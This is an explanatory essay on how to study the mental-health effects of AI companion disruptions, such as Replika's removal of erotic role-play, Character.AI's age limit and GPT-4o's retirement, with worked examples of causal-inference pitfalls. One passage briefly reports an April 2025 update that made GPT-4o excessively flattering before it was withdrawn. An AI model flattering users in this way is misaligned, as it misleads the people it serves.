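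A second analysis in the paper avoids this dispute because it compares students at the same college who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time. Longer exposure was again associated with worse mental health. This makes a harmful effect fairly likely, but its size is still very uncertain. Facebook in 2005 also lacked most of what people now associate with social media, including the news feed, so the number should not be applied to today's apps, let alone to chatbots.

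### When people choose the change themselves

People choose when to download an AI companion, unlike students, who had no say in when Facebook reached their campus. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used difference-in-differences to study people who had made this choice. They identified 3,451 people on Reddit who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep", and took each person's first post in a Replika community as the starting date. They then compared each person's posts from the year before that date with those from the year after.

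The study compared Replika users with three groups: people who discussed general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who discussed voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who had not posted about AI assistants at all. It matched Replika users with similar people by propensity score, the estimated probability that someone would take up a companion given their earlier behaviour. Relative to the comparison groups, Replika users wrote more about other people and expressed more grief. Their language also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thinking.

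Matching removes differences recorded before the starting date, and difference-in-differences removes differences that stay constant. Neither removes the effect of an event that made someone download a companion that week. Suppose two people have the same history and both score 20 for distress. One goes through a breakup that would raise her score to 35, but she downloads a companion, which lowers it to 30. The other stays at 20. The estimate would be that the companion raised distress by 10 points, when the companion actually lowered her distress by 5.

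The comparison with ChatGPT users helps rule out a general interest in technology as the explanation, but not the breakup, because people don't usually start using ChatGPT to get over one. A better comparison group would be people who also looked for comfort after a breakup but found it elsewhere, for example by joining a support forum.

The starting date is also a problem, because someone may use Replika privately for months and post about it only when something goes wrong. The researchers looked for users in posts from January 2023 onwards, and Replika removed erotic role-play early that year. Some people may have joined the forums because the removal upset them. If so, the researchers would be counting grief over losing part of a companion as an effect of starting to use one.

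The timing of an imposed change, such as a ban, doesn't depend on events in a user's life, such as a breakup. An analysis based on a ban therefore deserves more trust than an equally good analysis of people who chose to change their use, even if it has less detail about each person. But it estimates the effect of losing a companion, not the effect of starting to use one.

### Age limits in China and at Character.AI

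An age limit creates two groups in the same country, so comparing them helps separate its effect from that of other national events. It works as a natural experiment only if it changes what young people do, and China's limits on video games may not have. In November 2019 the government restricted players under 18 to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays. Zendle and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, analysed more than seven billion hours of play in China before and after the rule. Heavy play on an account in a given week became 1.14 times more likely, an increase the researchers considered too small to matter.

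The playing records show that the November 2019 rule did not noticeably reduce heavy play overall, but they are weaker evidence about teenagers because they did not include players' ages. If teenagers made up a fifth of heavy players and half of them stopped, the total would fall by only 10%, and a small rise among adults could hide that drop. A study of an age limit therefore needs each person's age. Heavy gaming may hardly have changed among Chinese teenagers either. If so, anyone who compared their mental health before and after the rule could have wrongly concluded that gaming has no effect on it.

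Character.AI's age limit affects companion users directly. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it would cap their chats at two hours a day and lower the cap over the following weeks. The event would suit a study with a comparison group, but none appears to have reported the effects on these users yet.

The most natural design would compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds who were all using Character.AI before the announcement. The two ages are similar, but many 18-year-olds have left school, and Thanksgiving fell two days after the deadline. A homesick student and a teenager still living with their parents may experience that week very differently. Adding people of the same ages who never used Character.AI would help to remove this difference. These are invented changes in a loneliness score:

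| | Aged 17 | Aged 18 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI users | +4 | +1 | +3 |
| Non-users | +2 | +1 | +1 |

Loneliness rose by 3 points more among 17-year-old users than among 18-year-old users. The corresponding difference among non-users was 1 point, so the *triple-difference* estimate of the age limit's effect is 2 points. This estimate assumes that without the limit, the gap between the ages would have changed equally among users and non-users.

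Because of the two-hour limit, users lost access at different times. Someone who chatted for five hours a day lost most of that time well before 25 November, while someone who chatted for 20 minutes may have noticed nothing until the end. Researchers should therefore end the baseline before 29 October and analyse light and heavy users separately. Light users lost access on a clearer date, although they too knew it was coming. Heavy users are more likely to be dependent, but for them the study would measure a gradual withdrawal.

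Some teenagers will have given a false age, and the company's checks may have mistaken some adults for children. Researchers should group people by true age, ideally from a source other than the Character.AI account, and find out who lost access. If 70% of the 17-year-old users lost it and 5% of the 18-year-olds lost it by mistake, being 17 raised the chance of losing access by 65 percentage points. Dividing the 2-point effect by 0.65 gives an effect of about 3.1 points among people who lost access because of their age. This assumes that the age limit affected people only by removing their access. The assumption would fail if, for example, a 17-year-old kept access with a false age but worried about being caught.

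Leaving out the teenagers who evaded the limit would be a mistake. They may be the most attached to their companions, so the remaining 17-year-olds would look less affected than the whole group would have been.

Some of the 17-year-olds may have moved to other companion apps, so a small effect would not show that they could do without a companion. The study should record total time with all chatbots. It should not restrict the analysis to people who stayed away from other apps, because those people probably missed their companion least.

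If the company restores open-ended chat when users turn 18, birthdays could provide a second natural experiment. Someone born in December 2007 would have waited only a few weeks, while someone born in October 2008 would have waited almost a year. Because access would return at different times, researchers should compare each person only with those still waiting. Turning 18 also changes other things, but researchers could estimate those effects from non-users who turn 18 in the same month. Since nobody chooses their birthday, this comparison would avoid much of the selection bias in studies of who takes up a companion. It could show whether people still want the companion back after a month, six months or nearly a year without it.

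## Feature removals and model retirements: interrupted time series

Researchers can study an age limit by comparing the teenagers who lose the service with the adults who keep it. They have no such comparison group when a company removes a feature or retires a model for every user on the same day. Instead, they use an interrupted time series, which uses the same users' earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without the change.

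### Level change and slope change

The usual method is a segmented regression, which fits one straight line before the event and another after it:

Outcome(t) = a + b × t + L × After(t) + S × After(t) × t + error(t)

Time t is the number of days since the event, so it is negative beforehand and 0 on the day itself. The variable After is 0 before the event and 1 from that day on. The old trend is b per day, and a is the level that trend would have reached on the day of the event. L is the level change, which is the jump at the event. S is the slope change, which is the new daily trend minus the old one.

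Suppose the share of posts expressing distress in a forum climbs steadily from 20% to 23% over the 30 days before a company removes a feature, then stays at 27% for the next 30 days. The average rises by 5.5 points, from 21.5% before the removal to 27% after it. But the share had already reached 23% by the time of the removal, so the jump is 4 points. The other 1.5 points come from the earlier rise.

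The share stays flat afterwards, but on the old trend it would have kept rising, so S is −0.1 and the effect shrinks every day.

| | Projected from the old trend | Observed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the removal | 23% | 27% | +4 points |
| 15 days later | 24.5% | 27% | +2.5 points |
| 30 days later | 26% | 27% | +1 point |

Whether the effect shrank depends on whether the old rise would have continued without the removal. If the rise came from complaints about an earlier problem and was about to level off at 23%, the removal still accounts for 4 points a month later. Data from after the removal can't show whether the rise would have continued, and the projection becomes less certain the further it extends. The jump is therefore usually more reliable than the slope change.

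An interrupted time series also needs a specific date for the change. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026), a theoretical paper, proposes that several small updates, each acceptable alone, may add up until users no longer recognise their companion. A segmented regression would include that gradual loss in the existing trend and show no effect.

### Why daily data look more certain than they are

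If a forum's users are unusually upset on Monday, they will probably still be upset on Tuesday, because they are reading the same threads and news. An ordinary regression assumes that each day's deviation from the trend is independent of the others. If the correlation between one day's deviation and the next day's is 0.5, 30 days contain only about as much information as 10 independent ones, and the true standard error is about 1.7 times the one the software reports.

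In the example, suppose the software reports the 4-point jump with a standard error of 1.5, which gives a 95% interval from about 1 to 7. The corrected standard error is 2.6, which widens the interval to about −1 to 9. The best estimate is still 4 points, but the interval now includes zero, so the evidence that anything happened is much weaker.

Researchers can estimate this correlation and build it into the model, or use standard errors that allow for it. They can also run a placebo test on the forum's own history. They pick 100 ordinary dates, pretend that the company removed the feature on each of them, and estimate the jump at each one. If 20 of the 100 false dates produce a jump of 4 points or more, a 4-point jump on the real date is not very surprising.

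### Replika in February 2023

The best-known feature removal began on 3 February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data immediately, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. The authority gave the company 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024).

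Luka, which makes Replika, responded by tightening its age checks. It also removed erotic role-play in every country without telling users. The feature was for paying subscribers, and a lifetime subscription cost $299.99. Companions that had flirted and exchanged sexual messages now bluntly changed the subject. Roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. Users did not know why the change had happened or how long it would last, and some described it as sexual rejection. Moderators of the Reddit forums posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

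On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February return to their original companion, including erotic role-play. Italy fined the company €5 million in 2025, and the app was still banned there in September 2026 (Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*).

### What changed on Reddit

De Freitas and colleagues collected all 12,793 archived posts, by 3,784 people, from January and February 2023 in Reddit forums with "replika" in their names. Of these posts, 3,072 were from before 3 February and 9,721 were from that day on. The researchers used software to label each post as positive, negative or neutral. The shares below are calculated from their daily averages.

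| | Before the removal | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative share | 25% | 38% |
| Positive share | 26% | 16% |

Negative posts rose sixfold, but people were also posting four times as much, so the 13-point rise in the negative share is a fairer measure of the change in mood, although it too depends on who was posting. The negative share stayed above its earlier level on almost every day until the end of February.

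The researchers compared averages, so they did not remove any trend already under way in January. A trend could explain all 13 points only if the negative share had been rising by about 0.44 points a day, from roughly 17% on 1 January to 32% on 2 February, which would be hard to miss. A rise of 0.1 points a day would account for about 3 of the 13.

The researchers did make two other comparisons. Averaged by day, the negative share rose by 11 points in 2023 but fell by 1 point over the same dates in 2022, which helps to rule out a seasonal cause such as Valentine's Day. The negative share also fell by 4 points after another Replika update, Ask Replika, in June 2023, so it does not rise after every update. Still, one other year and one other update are too few to show how much the forum's mood normally varies. Repeating the analysis with dozens of placebo dates would have been a better test.

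The significance tests also treat the days as independent. The t-statistic for the comparison with 2022 is 5.7. If the correlation from one day to the next were 0.5, the corrected t-statistic would be a little over 3, which is still strong evidence that the forums became more negative. With a correlation of 0.8, it would be about 2, on the edge of significance.

The type of negativity is less clear. Posts that used mental-health terms, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, or from 0.10% to 3.30%, so users were also behaving like angry customers. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness. In 60, the writer blamed changes in their Replika, and in 40, the writer felt they had lost it altogether.

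The latest version of this work appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. It covers 54,861 posts and adds OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Boles gives its results for the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum. Among posts expressing the loss of an attachment, roughly 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health.

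For Replika, the two versions give the same negative share after the removal but different shares before it, so the estimated rise is 13 percentage points in one and 25 in the other. The periods are almost the same length, so the researchers probably changed how they classified tone. The newer figure replaces the older one, but if a change of method can nearly double the estimate, the uncertainty is much larger than the standard errors alone would indicate.

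Replika's larger rise fits its focus on intimate relationships, but the two updates differed in other ways. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, whereas Luka gave no warning. Many people in a ChatGPT forum use the chatbot only for work. If half of the posters had no attachment to the old model, a 13-point rise overall could mean a 26-point rise among the rest. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports that in both cases, signs of poor mental health and longing for the old version were more common among people who wrote about the chatbot as a partner they were attached to.

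The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes an analysis of 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest against the loss of GPT-4o. About 27% of the posts showed emotional attachment to the model, but the study concluded that the protest's main cause was that users were forced to switch. Everyone in the sample was already part of the protest, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common such feelings were among ChatGPT's users.

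### Separating the order, the news and the update

Italy's order, the news coverage of it and the removal of erotic role-play happened at about the same time, so a segmented regression estimates a single jump and cannot separate their effects.

The order is the easiest explanation to set aside. It applied to Italians, while the removal reached users everywhere. Users were also confused about why the app had changed, which people upset about a regulator's decision would have known. Given this and the sad posts that blamed changes in the companion, most of the reaction was probably to the update.

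The effect of news coverage is harder to separate from that of the removal itself. Coverage can bring strangers into a forum and show existing users that others are upset, which may make them feel worse. But the removal caused much of the coverage, so a researcher could reasonably count it as part of the effect. That is the right choice for estimating what happens when a company removes a feature for everyone. A researcher estimating the effect on one person who loses the feature privately would have to exclude the effect of coverage.

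Free users are an imperfect comparison group for subscribers. They read the same news and had never had erotic role-play, but some reported that their companions' personalities had changed too. If the update also upset free users, comparing subscribers with them would understate its effect. Luka may also have adjusted its filters several times after the first change, although De Freitas and colleagues found signs that the first change mattered most.

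The restoration in March offers a better test, because it changed the companion without undoing the order or the news. If users were upset mainly about the lost feature, the negative share should have fallen soon after 24 March. The archive study ends on 28 February, so it can't test this. Luka let only people who had joined before February get their original companion back, so people who joined in the last days of January can also be compared with those who joined in the first days of February. The two groups should be similar, but neither had used their companion for long, so the comparison would reveal little about devoted users.

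### Experiments with imagined updates

In an experiment, researchers can change the companion without involving a regulator or the press. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine that the company had just updated their app. Some read that the companion was unchanged, while others read that it had become cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that they could return to the original version. All participants then rated how much they would mourn on a 100-point scale.

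| | No way back | Option to return |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

When a companion turned cold and there was no option to return, expected mourning rose by 42 points. Adding the option lowered it by about 12 points, but people still expected to mourn much more than those whose companion had not changed. Luka's restoration in March may therefore have helped users without fully repairing the loss. When the companion had not changed, offering the option made people expect to mourn more, perhaps because they suspected a hidden change.

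Even improvements can cause a sense of loss. In another experiment with 302 companion users, expected mourning was 13.9 points when the update changed nothing and 21.4 when it made the companion better at language. It was 40.0 when the update let the companion talk to thousands of other people at once and be in love with hundreds of them. Participants agreed that the last two updates made the companion more capable.

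Users also seem to distinguish mourning from ordinary disappointment. De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 120 Replika users, recruited with the help of the company's chief executive. The users' expected mourning averaged 64 points for the loss of their Replika, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Their expected disappointment was not clearly greater than for the loss of their favourite app or car. This is some evidence that grief, rather than lost convenience, explains users' reactions.

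These answers are all about imagined losses, and people can misjudge how they will feel. The review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey from the same series that reached users shortly after the real removal. Users who felt that their companion had become someone else mourned more and reported worse wellbeing. The causation could partly run the other way, since people who already feel low may be more likely to feel that their companion has changed.

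### Pooling 19 disruptions

Changes that follow a single event, such as Italy's ChatGPT ban, could always be a coincidence. Do and colleagues reduced this risk by analysing 19 companion disruptions together. An unrelated event may explain a jump at one company in one week, but such events are unlikely to coincide with disruptions on 19 different dates. From a longer list, they chose the disruptions that had a clear starting date and an active Reddit forum. They then collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums, covering the 90 days before each disruption and the 14 days after it.

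They used software to label posts and comments that expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and calculated each day's share. They also scored how positive and how emotionally intense the language of grief was. In simplified notation, their model for each daily share is:

Log-odds(i, t) = baseline(i) + trend(i) × t + controls(i, t) + L(i) × After(t) + S(i) × After(t) × t + error(i, t)

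This is a segmented regression with a separate line for each event i. It uses the log odds of a label, which is the logarithm of the ratio of posts with the label to posts without it.

The controls come from three forums that the disruptions should not have affected. A film forum reflects changes in the general mood online, a mental health forum reflects events that make people anxious everywhere, and a forum about Amazon's voice assistant Alexa reflects talk about a similar technology. The model estimates how closely each control forum tracks the companion forum and adjusts by only that much, whereas difference-in-differences subtracts the comparison group's whole change. The mental health forum is a slightly risky choice because people who have lost a companion may go there for help. Distress there would then rise too, and the adjustment would remove part of the real effect.

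The researchers used partial pooling instead of simply averaging the 19 separate estimates. This method pulls each event's estimate towards the average, and pulls harder when the event's data are noisy, so a few extreme results from small forums don't dominate. Suppose the average jump is 10% and true jumps typically differ from it by 5 points. If a small forum shows a jump of 40% with a standard error of 10 points, its own data get a weight of 5² ÷ (5² + 10²), or 0.2, and the estimate becomes 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 16%. With a standard error of 2.5 points, the weight would be 0.8 and the estimate 34%.

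For an event with average risk factors, the jumps were:

| Posts expressing | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |

Grief language also became more intense, by about 0.23 standard deviations, though the interval for this estimate includes zero too. Depression and loneliness showed no clear average jump.

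Do and colleagues report the result for suicidal thoughts despite its interval because they used a different rule to decide which effects to keep, one that limited the expected share of reported effects with the wrong sign to 5%. By that standard, suicidal expression probably rose, but the rise could have been tiny.

A percentage change in odds can sound larger than it is. If 5% of posts in a forum normally express anxiety, a 10.1% increase in the odds raises the share to about 5.5%. If 1% express suicidal thoughts, an 11.5% increase in the odds adds roughly one post in every thousand, which still matters because the subject is suicide.

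Correlated days are a problem here too, because the model has no term linking one day's error to the next, so its intervals may be too narrow. Pooling the events reduces this problem, since much of the uncertainty about the average comes from differences between events. But widening the interval for either anxiety or stress by 4% would make it include zero. The evidence that disruptions raise distress on average is therefore only suggestive, despite the 7.1 million posts.

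These figures describe posts rather than patients, and *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* warns against treating such measures as clinical diagnoses. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, also finds that the available evidence does not establish emotional dependency on AI companions as a clinical disorder.

### Which disruptions brought larger reactions

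To find out why some disruptions were worse than others, Do and colleagues rated each event as high or low on four risk factors:

- whether it removed or greatly restricted something that sustained the relationship
- whether it directly affected a vulnerable group, such as children
- whether the company failed to explain it adequately in advance
- whether the company offered no practical help with the transition, such as exported conversations, temporary access to the old model, or a refund.

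They rated these factors without using people's reactions, because using them would have made the argument circular. The two GPT-4o events illustrate the first factor. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days. Users disliked the update, but it rates low on this factor because they kept the same model. The later removal of GPT-4o rates high.

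The table shows how much larger the immediate jump in odds was when each factor was high, with the others held constant. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Posts expressing | Lost something that sustained the relationship | No help with the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | +46% (+10% to +91%) | No clear difference |
| Loneliness | +35% (+3% to +77%) | +49% (+7% to +108%) |
| Stress | +12% (−1% to +28%) | No clear difference |
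| Depression | +10% (−1% to +21%) | +8% (−3% to +19%) |

These differences are larger than the average jumps, but most of the intervals are very wide. The pattern fits the idea in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* that users judge whether a companion is still the same by the features that matter most to the relationship rather than by how much of the system has changed.

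When users lost something that sustained the relationship, their language of grief became more intense but also more positive, which looks odd. De Freitas and colleagues may have found the reason in the Replika forums, where posts that the software labelled joyful also increased. Many of these posts were ironic, or expressed affection and nostalgia for the old companion, as grieving people often do for whoever they have lost.

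Poor communication was not clearly linked to a larger jump, but after badly communicated changes the odds of depressed posts rose by about 1.4% more per day. In an experiment that Do and colleagues cite, Kim and colleagues found that warning people before ending an immersive AI interaction reduced their sense of loss, so advance notice may still help. Vulnerability made no clear difference either, but this result does not show that children cope as well as adults, because only 9 of the 30 events on the original list affected a vulnerable group and even fewer may have reached the analysis.

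Comparing events also brings back the selection problem, because companies that offer help with the transition may have planned the whole change better or may have less attached users. For example, Inflection let users of its Pi chatbot export their conversations when it turned towards business products. If people were less attached to Pi than to Replika, a mild reaction would not show that the export helped. The experiment with an option to return is better evidence that practical help reduces the harm, although participants only imagined the loss. Companies provided no such help in 22 of the 30 events, and *"Death" of a Chatbot* found that no platform had designed an ending for these relationships.

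The reactions mostly faded. After events without transition support, the odds that a post expressed loneliness fell by an extra 3.8% a day, which would cancel the extra jump in about 10 days. After events that removed something relational, the extra depression would be gone in about a week and the extra stress in about 12 days. Suicidal expression had the largest extra jump after these relational removals and showed no clear extra decline afterward.

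However, a straight line describes recovery poorly. By the end of the 14 days, the fitted line for loneliness is lower for unsupported events than for supported ones, but leaving users without help is unlikely to make them less lonely within a fortnight. More plausibly, loneliness fell quickly and then levelled off, or the most upset people stopped posting.

### Events that entered because users objected

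The way Do and colleagues chose events may also have inflated the average jumps. They required a documented negative reaction unless users had lost their companion entirely. That exception covers the 11 withdrawals on their list of 30 events and perhaps a few others, so most of the 30 qualified because users had visibly objected. Even if all 11 withdrawals reached the final analysis, around 8 of its 19 events qualified that way.

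Such a rule can produce an apparent effect when there is none. Suppose 40 updates do not affect users at all. By chance, the odds of an anxious post are 12% higher than expected in the fortnight after 20 of them and 12% lower after the other 20. If users complain only in the 20 high-anxiety fortnights, and only those updates enter the study, it will find a 12% rise in the odds of an anxious post. Complaints may also track anxiety more loosely. If 15 of the 20 updates in the study had a high-anxiety fortnight and 5 had a low-anxiety one, it will find a 6% rise, which is about the size of the estimated jump in stress.

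The real bias is probably smaller, because withdrawals were included whether or not users objected, and people usually complain about a change because it affected them. More likely, the effects are real but larger than those of an ordinary update. If so, the averages are reasonable estimates for changes that users protest or that remove a companion, but poor estimates for routine model changes.

The finding about lost relationships, which compares high-risk with low-risk events, should be more reliable than the average rise in anxiety. All 8 events on the original list that left the relationship's main supports in place needed an objection to qualify, whereas many of the events that removed one were withdrawals, which qualified anyway. The rule should therefore have inflated the reactions to the milder events more, making the true difference between the two groups larger than the estimate,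 though this is far from certain with so few events.

A researcher could avoid the problem by listing every model change in the companies' release notes before looking at any forum. Many of those changes would probably show no jump, and including them would give a fairer estimate of how often an update harms users.

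## Whether online posts show how users are doing

Most of the evidence on how people feel when an AI product changes comes from public posts, including the estimates for Replika and for the 19 pooled companion disruptions. These estimates include only people who chose to post, and they rely on software to label which posts express distress. A removal can change who posts and how they write, even if users feel no worse than before.

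### Who posts, and what prompts them

A few people can write many of the posts that researchers study, so a percentage of posts can differ greatly from a percentage of people. Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* covers 1,482 English posts on X that used the #Keep4o hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025, and found attachment to GPT-4o in 402 of them (about 27%). Only 381 accounts wrote the 1,482 posts. More than half of those accounts posted once, while the ten most active wrote 416 posts between them, including 79 from one account. In principle, those ten accounts could have written all 402 posts that showed attachment, though that is very unlikely.

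People who did not mind losing GPT-4o had little reason to use a hashtag asking OpenAI to keep it, so a sample of posts with that hashtag could make the typical user look more distressed than they were. The sample also misses people who were upset but told nobody, which could hide some of the worst cases.

The number of posts is also a poor guide to how many people a change affected. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February, when only about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose the model each day. There were fewer posts in August, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, which had been the default model.

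Many of the people posting were trying to persuade OpenAI to restore the model. Of the 598 replies in Lai's sample, 231 addressed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and another 60 addressed the company's account. Describing their grief was a sensible way to put pressure on the company, and OpenAI restored the model within days. The grief may well have been sincere, but Lai warns that people writing for an audience may amplify what they feel.

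### When the membership of a forum changes

In this invented example, a company changes its companion app and new people arrive in the app's forum.

| | Posters | In distress | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| After: the same people | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| After: newcomers | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| After: everyone | 300 | 60 | 20% |

The share in distress doubles although nobody got worse, because the 50 distressed newcomers already felt that way before they joined.

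Posting in the Replika forums quadrupled after the company removed erotic role-play, and the extra posts could account for the whole rise in negativity that De Freitas and colleagues found. If the usual 93 posts a day had stayed as negative as before, only 42% of the 281 extra posts would have had to be negative to produce that rise.

The newcomers could also be long-standing users who were happy until their companion changed and then looked for others in the same position. In that case the removal did harm them. The forum's data would look the same either way, so a researcher needs information about the newcomers from before they arrived.

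One remedy is to follow the same accounts over time. In the example, this correctly gives 10% both times, but it would miss any harm to people who had never posted before. It also gives wrong results when people leave. If 6 of the 10 distressed regulars stop posting, the distressed share of those who remain falls to 4 in 94, and the forum appears to recover. Checking what each account wrote elsewhere on the site helps with newcomers, but not with people who have stopped posting everywhere.

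Researchers should also report counts alongside shares. In the example, the number of people in distress rises from 10 to 60, and a moderator looking for volunteers needs to know that. A researcher who saw that the number of posters had tripled would know to check who the new ones are before interpreting the share.

Weighting by past activity keeps occasional posters in the analysis without letting a surge of them dominate it. Suppose frequent posters write 80% of a forum's posts before a change and 40% afterwards, and occasional posters write the rest. In both periods, 5% of frequent posters' posts and 30% of occasional posters' posts express distress. The overall share of posts expressing distress rises from 10% to 20%, but it stays at 10% if the researcher keeps the two groups at their old weights of 80% and 20%. Brand-new accounts have no past activity to weight by, so the researcher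 has to report them separately. Counting each account at most once a day also limits the influence of a person who posts 79 times.

### What a classifier detects

Do and colleagues used classifiers to find posts expressing depression, anxiety, stress or suicidal thoughts. Earlier researchers had trained these classifiers on Reddit forums about those problems, such as r/depression and r/SuicideWatch. The classifiers learn which words and short phrases people use in a depression forum, for example. Writing that way is a reasonable clue that someone is depressed, as long as other people write differently.

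People who have lost an AI companion may write too much like suicidal people for a classifier to tell them apart. *"Death" of a Chatbot* notes that Replika users called their changed companions "hollow" and "lobotomized", and that Soulmate's users held digital funerals. Protesters beg a company not to kill a model. A classifier trained on a suicide forum may flag any of these posts for words like "kill", "dead" and "lost". Some of the writers will be suffering badly, but grief is not in itself a symptom of depression, and someone joking about a funeral may be neither grieving nor depressed.

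A small change in vocabulary is enough to produce a false result. Earlier evaluations put the classifiers' accuracy at about 90%. Suppose that one of them catches 90% of posts with suicidal thoughts and wrongly flags 10% of all others. If 10 posts in 1,000 express suicidal thoughts, it flags 9 of those and 99 others, for a total of 108. Now suppose that a removal fills the forum with talk of death, and the share of other posts wrongly flagged rises to 11%. The total rises to about 118 and the odds of a flag increase by about 10%, even though the number of suicidal posts hasn't changed. The average increases in anxiety and suicidal expression across the pooled disruptions were roughly that size.

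The true rate of wrong flags in companion forums may be much lower than 10%. There is also some evidence against wrong flags as the explanation for the jump in anxiety. Talk of loss and death should trigger the depression classifier at least as easily as the anxiety classifier, yet depression showed no clear average jump. But the study's control forums cannot rule out this explanation, because people discussing films do not change their vocabulary when a companion app changes.

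The way to find out is to have people read a sample of the posts.

1. Draw posts that the classifier flagged and posts that it did not, from both before and after the event.
2. Remove the dates, and as far as possible any mention of the event.
3. Have two people label each post independently, separating the writer's own current distress from grief for the companion, anger at the company and jokes.
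4. Work out the classifier's precision (the share of flagged posts that readers agree with) and recall (the share of the readers' cases that it flagged), separately for each period.

The classifier might flag 10% of posts before the event and 15% after it, while readers agree with 60% of the earlier flags and 40% of the later ones. The confirmed share is then 6% of posts both times, so the apparent rise comes from the classifier's mistakes.

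Lai checked lists of words and phrases in this way. When the list for complaints about lost choice flagged a post, readers agreed 84% of the time, but the list found only about a tenth of the posts readers had identified. Those figures imply that readers saw the complaint in roughly 660 posts and the list flagged about 80. Lai therefore treats the estimates from these lists as rough lower bounds.

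Word lists can also create the pattern a researcher is looking for. Lai found the language of rights in 52% of the 31 posts that described the change as forced on users, compared with about 15% of the rest, and suggests that coercion turned private grievances into a protest. But Lai's example phrases for coercion include "removed without consent", and the examples for rights include "consent", so the same words could count toward both. Lai reports keeping the two lists separate, so the overlap may be small, but with only 31 posts, a few counted this way could noticeably raise the 52%.

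### Three studies of GPT-4o's removal

Estimates of how many posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o vary widely. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts, over 90% of them from X, written within 48 hours of the model's removal in August 2025. Naito chose this short window because OpenAI kept adjusting GPT-5 without saying so, so later posts might have been reactions to a different model.

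| Study | Posts | What the share counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai | 1,482 in English, August 2025 | Posts showing attachment to the model | 27% |
| Naito | 76 in English, August 2025 | Posts showing attachment to the model | 38% |
| Naito | 74 in Japanese, August 2025 | Posts showing attachment to the model | 78% |
| Wu | 57,419 interpretable posts in many languages, August 2025 to March 2026 | Posts giving trust or the relationship as a reason to keep the model | 15% |

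Naito attributes the difference between languages to culture, arguing that Japanese users are more likely to see themselves through their relationships. A coding rule may also have widened the difference, because Naito put posts with an ambiguous emotional tone in the more emotional category, and these were more common in Japanese.

The second coder was an AI model, and Naito settled the disagreements. The study reports a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.82. But with 27 disagreements in 150 posts, the coders agreed 82% of the time before that correction, so kappa should be nearer 0.70. Even so, reversing all 27 decisions would not quite close the 40-point gap between languages. The Japanese posts probably did express more attachment, but whether Japanese users felt more of it depends on who chose to post in each language.

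The English figures of 27% and 38% come from the same event and mostly the same site, but the researchers used different search terms, dates and definitions, which is enough to explain the gap. Lai also put 33% of posts under a broader code, for treating GPT-4o as more than a tool.

A measure of mood would miss most of the reasons and demands in these posts, which Wu classified using another AI model, GPT-4o mini. About 40% of the posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. Of these, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, but 31% mentioned the model's style or the quality of its responses, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement (a post could give two reasons). Almost half of all the interpretable posts made a specific demand, most often that OpenAI explain itself or take responsibility.

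Only 2% of the posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o, but more people may have switched than this suggests, since anyone who had settled happily on another model had little reason to keep using the hashtag. Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, by comparing several AI models' labels with one human reader's on 200 posts. For trust and relationships, the human agreed moderately with the models' majority label (kappa = 0.62). Wu draws no conclusions about individual users' psychological states, which seems right for this kind of data.

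### Whether the newer models had less empathy

Many of the protesters said the newer models were colder. Researchers can test that claim on the models directly, without working out who posts. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) gave GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini and GPT-5-mini the same 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Each conversation had ten user messages, and each model went through it five times, for a total of 2,100 responses. Another AI model scored every response from 1 to 10 on six scales.

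| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

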